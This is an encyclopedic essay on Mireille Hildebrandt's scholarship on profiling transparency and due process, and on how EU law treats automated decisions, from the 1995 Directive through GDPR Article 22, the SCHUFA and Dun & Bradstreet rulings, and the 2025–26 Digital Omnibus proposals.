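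A duty to disclose consequences also avoids part of the problem of complexity, because a lender can know that its software tends to refuse certain kinds of applicants without being able to explain why. But the duty covers only "envisaged" effects, and the controller describes them. A tobacco company that gives a smoker free cigarettes would be unlikely to disclose that it expects them to keep the smoker smoking. The final GDPR kept a version of the duty in different words.

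### Due process after the computational turn

*Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn* (2013), which Hildebrandt edited with Katja de Vries, examines how data mining affects the assumptions on which the law rests. It treats due process as the right to contest how profiling systems categorise people and decide about them. After an introduction by de Vries, its three parts cover data science, machines that anticipate what people will do, and resistance and solutions.

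De Vries begins with a parable and a first analysis, in which she compares learning algorithms partly to a pair of glasses and partly to a guide dog. Glasses extend what their wearer can see, whereas a dog can surprise its owner and change what she notices. The comparison suits the two types of TET rather well, because people can inspect a lens but get to know a dog by watching how it behaves, which is closer to counter-profiling.

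Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, contrasts due process with "data behaviourism", her name for predicting what people will do from data alone, without asking them for their reasons. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum discuss obfuscation, in which people give data collectors large amounts of misleading information. This may work against advertisers, but a mortgage applicant would have to lie on the application form to use it. Koops's chapter is about the transparency of decisions, which fits his 2005 view that the law should look at how organisations use data.

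The publisher, Routledge, quotes Devin Frank's review in the *Birkbeck Law Review* (2014). Frank noted that the book aimed to study effects on values such as privacy and autonomy, but he praised its discussions of the technologies and their moral implications as "thought-provoking and fascinating".

### Double contingency

Hildebrandt's chapter *Profile transparency by design?* begins by defining due process broadly, as people's ability to *effectively* challenge decisions that matter a good deal to their lives. People can do this only if they know about a decision and can foresee how it will affect them, so due process seems to require transparency, or at least some symmetry of knowledge.

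She then borrows from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who called a person split into separate data a "dividual". The applicant becomes a postcode, an age and a job tenure, which the lender can recombine with other people's data. Hildebrandt asks whether profilers "virtualise" people or merely "de-realise" them when they build large numbers of anonymous profiles and apply them to large populations. Roughly, virtualising would open up new possibilities for the applicant, while de-realising would only detach the data from her life.

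Hildebrandt next turns to double contingency, a concept from the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann. It describes a situation in which what each of two people does depends on what they expect the other to do. Suppose the applicant goes to see a bank manager. She wears a suit because she expects him to look for signs of steadiness. He expects applicants to dress up, so he ignores the suit and asks about her last job. She notices and changes her approach. Neither can be certain of the other, and they may well misunderstand each other, but Hildebrandt considers such misunderstandings productive because new meaning can come out of them. In her view, this mutual anticipation helps form a self and a society. It has always needed shared means of keeping meanings stable, such as language, writing and print.

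Hidden profiling makes anticipation one-sided. A lender's software predicts what an applicant will do, but she cannot work out what it predicts, and may not know that it predicts anything, so she cannot adjust how she presents herself in response.

Hildebrandt looks for a remedy in the work of the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. His term "tertiary retention" refers to memory that people store outside themselves, in books or databases, and "introjection" means taking it in and making it their own. Readers learned to do this with books, and Stiegler wanted a new Enlightenment in which people would learn to do it with digital memory. Hildebrandt connects this to a new rule of law. She concludes that a new double contingency requires transparent profiles at the level of the digital infrastructure. But she accepts that transparency can never be complete, and compares it to the way Renaissance painters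 used light and shadow together. Because people have limited attention, a good tool would light up what they need to know and leave the rest in shadow.

Lenders would object that applicants will game a profile they can see. If a year in the same job improves the rate, people will stay for the year, even if some plan to resign the month after, and job tenure will predict less. On Hildebrandt's account, this adjustment is much of the purpose of letting people see their profiles, since people adjust to one another in the same way. The argument is persuasive for mortgages but less so for detecting money laundering, because launderers would study a published profile to avoid matching it.

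### Overload, secrets and black boxes

In 2008, Hildebrandt herself had raised three difficulties with her proposal, one of which was information overload. Written notices about every profile would overwhelm people, and having to read them would take away the convenience of surroundings that need no attention. She wanted interfaces that give people "a feel" for how their surroundings interpret them and let them experiment to see what triggers a response. Technical details would stay available for people who want to go to court. For the mortgage applicant, the interface might be a slider that shows how the rate changes as she changes her answers.

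Hildebrandt had less to offer on trade secrets. The preamble to the 1995 Directive acknowledged the conflict between access rights and companies' secrets, and she complained that nobody had seriously tried to resolve it. She wrote that the right to learn the logic of the processing was an "empty shell" as long as secrecy prevailed. Her own proposals partly avoid this problem, because a lender can state the consequences of a low score without publishing its formula and cannot keep its quotes secret from the people who receive them.

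The last difficulty was that some systems might become too complex for anyone to explain. Hildebrandt expected profiling systems to repair and manage themselves until even their designers could not open the black box. Even if they could, no human could follow what went on inside, and checking it would take another machine at least as powerful. In 2008 she only urged lawyers, politicians and engineers to work together while the systems were still being built. A decade later she proposed preregistration and agonistic machine learning, which are better answers because outsiders can dispute how developers designed a system without tracing each of its outputs.

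### The critics of 2018

*Being Profiled*, which Bayamlıoğlu and colleagues edited as a sequel to the 2008 book, includes a group of essays on transparency. In her introduction, Hildebrandt reverses Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". She writes that we exist because others "think us" (*cogitas ergo sum*), and that people profiled by machines have to anticipate how the machines profile them. Several contributors doubted that transparency would help those people much.

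Hoepman (2018), in *Transparency is the perfect cover-up (if the sun does not shine)*, cites the 2008 volume among the works that recommend transparency. He compares transparency to open-source software, where programmers like to say that bugs don't survive many pairs of eyes. But experts are few and look mostly at famous projects, so most automated decisions would go unexamined even if every organisation published everything. An explanation can also be reasonable without being the real one, as when a lender cites an address that stands in for religion. And an explanation is useless to someone who has no power to challenge the decision. Hoepman would outlaw decision processes that are hard to explain and set up independent platforms to verify the others.

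Hildebrandt's definition of due process already answers the point about power, since she asks for an effective capability to contest, not just information. The shortage of experts is a more serious problem for her, because an interface that gives the applicant a feel for the lender's profile doesn't equip the applicant to show that the profile is unsound.

Vedder (2018), in *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems*, imagines Mary, who owns a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier. Data mining shows that people who own both have a higher risk of an incurable disease. Mary reads about the finding in a journal and is frightened. But the profile is non-distributive, so she may be in perfect health, and if she sold the car she would no longer belong to the group. Patients in many countries have a right not to know the incidental results of medical tests,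 and Vedder asks whether people need similar protection from profiles.

This complicates a right to know. Hildebrandt's tools could accommodate Mary's wishes by giving her information only when she asked, but she would have to decide whether to ask before knowing what she might learn. Vedder also thinks transparency is not enough on its own, because someone must still judge whether a disclosed profile is fair. He suggests authorities with a broad membership, including ethicists and lawyers, and powers that extend beyond personal data.

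González Fuster (2018) argues in *Transparency as translation in data protection* that disclosure gives people the controller's own story about its practices rather than a view of what is going on. In her words, it is "not a veil that is lifted, but a veil that is woven". The GDPR requires controllers to inform people in clear and intelligible language. To do so, a controller must first imagine who its readers are and what they can understand, so it profiles them before it tells them anything. Facebook, for example, had decided that she should read its data policy in French, while Spotify at first insisted on Dutch.

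Her objection applies to Type A tools and to the picture of light and shadow, because whoever runs the tool decides what stays hidden. It applies less to counter-profiling, because an applicant who compares quotes relies on what the lender does rather than what it tells her. The makers of her software will still have their own idea of what she can understand.

Delacroix and Veale (2019), in *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self*, argue for going beyond this sort of "epistemic" counter-profiling. They hold that ethical agency requires, among other things, a gap between the self people present and the self they conceal. Showing people their profiles does not restore that gap, so the older privacy-enhancing technologies are still needed.

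Large online platforms now let users click on an advertisement to see some of the reasons it reached them. Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has also required all but the smallest platforms to disclose the main parameters they used to choose who sees an advertisement. The smoker might learn that she saw a tobacco-friendly advertisement because of her age and her online grocery shopping. But the platform would not have to tell her what the advertiser expected her to do next, which is what Hildebrandt most wanted her to know.

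## Automated decisions, from the 1995 Directive to Article 22 GDPR

EU law has had a special rule on automated decisions since 1995. Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender consults a credit agency, whose software gives her a score of 58 out of 100, and refuses her because it requires at least 65. Her options depend partly on which information counts as hers and partly on whether software or a person made the decision.

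In 2008 Hildebrandt held that the score is the applicant's personal data but the group profile behind it is not. Under the Data Protection Directive, the applicant could therefore ask to see her score of 58, but not the profile that produced it or an account of how the agency had made that profile.

### Four pitfalls in Article 15

Article 15 of the Directive offered another way to address profiling, because it concerned decisions. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects for them or significantly affected them, if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them. Hildebrandt found four pitfalls in it.

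- People may have to invoke the right. Hildebrandt took this point from the legal scholar Lee Bygrave. If the applicant never objects, the lender may not have broken the law at all.
- The exceptions are wide. A company could leave a decision about a contract to software if it granted the person's request, or if it had safeguards such as letting her put her point of view. National law could authorise other automated decisions.
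- Routine human involvement defeats the right. If a clerk at the lender confirms every refusal with a click, software no longer takes the decision alone.
- People don't know that they are subject to such decisions. The Directive also gave them a right to learn the logic of the processing, but an applicant who thinks a loan officer turned her down has no reason to ask for it.

Hildebrandt concluded that it was almost impossible to check whether companies complied. Following the privacy researcher Gus Hosein, she thought the American approach might work better in practice, because Americans had constitutional claims and a more vigilant civil society.

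The clerk's click matters a great deal for loans but less for ambient intelligence, because surroundings that adjust in real time leave no room for a clerk. The obstacle there is the requirement that the decision have a significant effect, which Hildebrandt did not count among the four obstacles. Refusing a loan has such an effect, but showing a smoker one reassuring news item probably does not. Hildebrandt nevertheless worries about the combined effect of many such nudges.

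### What the GDPR changed

Article 22 of the GDPR, which replaced Article 15 in 2018, keeps the basic rule that people have a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and a controller, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

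The GDPR also defines profiling, which the Directive did not. Under Article 4(4), profiling is automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as her economic situation, health or reliability. The agency is profiling when it scores the applicant. When it mines thousands of old loans for a pattern, it is profiling under Hildebrandt's definition, but less clearly under Article 4(4), because it is not yet evaluating anyone in particular. If it has truly anonymised the records first, the GDPR does not apply to the mining. The legal definition is closer to Koops's view that the law should concentrate on how organisations use profiles.

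Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a controller to tell people, without being asked, that it takes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. The controller must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for them. The phrase "envisaged consequences" developed from the draft clause on "envisaged effects" that Hildebrandt had praised in 2012. Article 15 lets people request the same information later.

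Of the four pitfalls, the GDPR did most to address ignorance, because companies now have to inform people without being asked. But this duty is certain only for decisions that fall under Article 22. The pitfall of routine human involvement remains because the article kept the word "solely", so a lender that has a clerk click on every refusal may argue that it owes the applicant neither the safeguards nor the information.

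The GDPR narrowed the exception for contracts. Automation must now be *necessary* for the contract, and a company can no longer skip the safeguards by granting the request. But the GDPR also added an exception for explicit consent, which people who need a loan are likely to give. The protection is still worded as a "right", which left open whether people had to invoke it.

### The dispute over explanations

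Before the GDPR took effect, scholars argued about whether the applicant could demand an explanation of her refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), said she could not. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from one of a specific decision. Before the agency scores anyone, it can describe the types of data it uses and what a score is for. It can say which of the applicant's details counted towards her 58, and how heavily, only after it has scored her.

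They found the second kind of explanation only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which helps to interpret the regulation but is not binding by itself. The binding safeguards in Article 22 omit an explanation that an earlier draft had included, so they inferred that legislators had left it out on purpose. They took the notice required by Articles 13 and 14 to cover the system's general workings, and read Article 15 the same way. They concluded that the GDPR gives people only a limited "right to be informed".

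In their opening footnote, Wachter and colleagues list Hildebrandt's *The New Imbroglio* (2016) among the works claiming that the GDPR mandates a right to explanation. They also list a paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, whom they then accuse of confusing the binding articles with the recital.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later in 2017, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 do create a right to explanation, whatever it is called, because information about the logic is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights, such as an applicant's right to contest a refusal. They also rejected the sharp distinction between system and decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, someone who understands the model and knows the input can work out why the applicant scored 58. Wachter and colleagues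 concede much of this for simple models that the company discloses in full, and credit scoring has often used simple models, but Wachter and colleagues have a stronger case when the model is complicated.

### Hildebrandt on decisions made upstream

Hildebrandt returned to the subject in April 2022, when she reviewed an article by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. She treats Article 22 as a default prohibition, which companies must obey whether or not anybody objects. She relies on the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, which had interpreted Article 22 the same way. If that interpretation is right, the first of her four pitfalls no longer applies.

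Automated decisions often rest on profiles that are not personal data because they are meant to fit many people. She also reads Article 22 as an attempt to bring the use of such profiles under data protection law, including profiles mined from other people's data, though its text does not state this purpose. On this reading, Article 22 partly solves the problem she raised in 2008. It gives the applicant rights when someone applies the profile to her and the effect is serious, but no say over how the agency built it.

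Binns and Veale were interested in decisions that pass through several stages, as the loan does. Hildebrandt sets out five difficulties that they identified.

1. Human review of the process as a whole can still leave some people without any. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, the software rejects the 200 with the lowest scores, and loan officers read the other 800 files. The lender can truthfully report that people review most applications, but no person has looked at the 200.
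2. The GDPR does not make clear where the decision is. It might be the agency's score or the lender's refusal.
3. It is uncertain whether a potential effect is enough, or whether the effect must have occurred. A low score may sit in the agency's database for years before anybody asks for it.
4. Automated systems in the background can have a major effect whatever human input there is in front. An applicant may talk to a helpful adviser who can offer only the loans that the software has already selected.
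5. The GDPR looks at the final decision and ignores how earlier automated decisions shape the options of whoever takes it. Hildebrandt thought this perhaps the most significant of the five. A loan officer who sees "58, high risk" at the top of a file is no longer judging the file afresh.

The last two difficulties extend Hildebrandt's 2008 point about routine human involvement. She had in mind a person who adds nothing to the decision, whereas Binns and Veale's loan officer may think hard and still be swayed by the computer's suggestion, because people tend to defer to such suggestions.

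Hildebrandt had grown impatient with the debate over a right to explanation. In Jotwell she praised Binns and Veale for escaping a "rabbit hole of fruitless speculations" about whether the right exists, what it could mean for opaque systems, and whether explanations are due before or after a decision. She agreed with them that the answers depend on the circumstances and on the protection the GDPR is meant to provide. That is close to Selbst and Powles's method, though she did not want to join the argument. She also warned that new AI laws covering only systems that learn from data would leave gaps, since a lender can refuse people just as automatically using hand-written rules.

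### Is the score itself a decision?

Hildebrandt's review mentioned a pending case that would test the problem of upstream decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU decided that case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, in December 2023. Lawyers call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she thought wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, took the decisions.

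The judgment's description of SCHUFA's method matches Hildebrandt's account of group profiles. The agency assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group has.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As to the effects, the German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

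The court's main practical reason was to avoid a gap in the law. If only the lender were treated as taking a decision, the agency would not have to tell the applicant about the logic involved, and the lender could not do so because it generally doesn't know it. The ruling puts the duty on the agency, which has the information.

The Court of Justice of the EU also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that individuals do not have to invoke. This removes Hildebrandt's first pitfall with more authority than the Data Protection Board could. The ruling also helps a good deal with routine human involvement, because the agency's score no longer escapes Article 22 when a clerk at the lender clicks to confirm the refusal. But much depends on the word "strongly". The answer would be easy if a lender turned down 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but harder if it turned down 60 after officers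 had read each file, and those officers might still have deferred to the score more than they realised.

The exceptions in Article 22 still apply after the ruling. The German court had asked whether a provision of German data protection law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. It doubted this, because the provision regulates the use of scores but not their production, and the Court of Justice left the German court to decide. The ruling also does little for people who don't know they have been scored. OQ asked questions because she had been refused, but someone who only receives a worse offer may never ask.

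### What the agency must explain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused it to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score, but the score showed that her credit standing was very good.

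CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose the logic. The agency challenged the order, but a court held in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that decision but declined to do so, although the agency had provided nothing more. CK then went to court herself. An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive the formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

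The Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It reasoned that people cannot contest a decision they don't understand, which is in substance Selbst and Powles's argument. The Court used recital 71 to interpret the binding article, so the recital's weak status did not settle the matter, as Wachter and colleagues had expected it would. They were right about the scope, however, since the ruling concerns only decisions covered by Article 22.

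The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, and the agency cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant might learn, for example, that three years at her address instead of one would have raised her score from 58 to 66. Hildebrandt wanted her transparency tools to let people experiment in much the same way, but here the agency does it for the applicant.

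Such an answer helps someone who wants a loan next year, but it is less useful for showing that the profile is unfair. If a different postcode would also have produced a 66, the applicant still doesn't know whether the postcode stands in for ethnic origin. To find out, she would need results for many other people.

Companies often object that such material is secret. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that an agency claiming trade secrets, or the privacy of other people in its data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access as a rule whenever it would endanger a trade secret, as an Austrian provision did. In 2008 Hildebrandt complained that secrecy made the right to know the logic of automated decisions meaningless. Secrecy alone can no longer defeat that right,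 but the applicant may have to rely on an official who has seen the profile and cannot show it to her.

Enforcement is the weaker part. CK had an enforceable decision in her favour in 2019 but was still in court over it more than five years later, and few people would persist that long over €10 a month.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The article would list the conditions under which companies may take automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

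EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they would have less reason to do so if the article simply listed conditions, even though "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" can cover exactly the same cases. The change to the necessity test in the contract exception, which EDRi also criticised, matters more. At present, a loan applicant can argue that automation was not necessary because a loan officer could have read her file. Under the proposal that argument would fail, and the exceptions Hildebrandt thought too wide in 2008 would become wider. The safeguards would still apply, so the applicant could ask for human intervention after a refusal.

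The proposal also affects the right of access, which is the basis for the right to an explanation. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse requests from people who abuse that right for purposes other than protecting their data. Under such a rule, an applicant who wants the logic behind a decision in order to sue the lender might be refused. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, would instead require controllers to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention.

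Member states were also wary of the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise appeared to have removed the change. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later draft reworded the preamble to state that individuals have a right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions.

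The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), reports that it keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data. White's report does not mention Article 22, so the early compromise may have changed. Parliament has not yet settled its position. *Ranking*, by the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament have tabled to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expected Parliament to agree its position in February 2027 and then negotiate a final text with the Council.

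In December 2026, Article 22 still applies as legislators wrote it in 2016 and as the Court has interpreted it since. A separate regulation with a confusingly similar name, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is already in force. It amends the AI Act and the rules on aviation safety and machinery (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), but not the GDPR.
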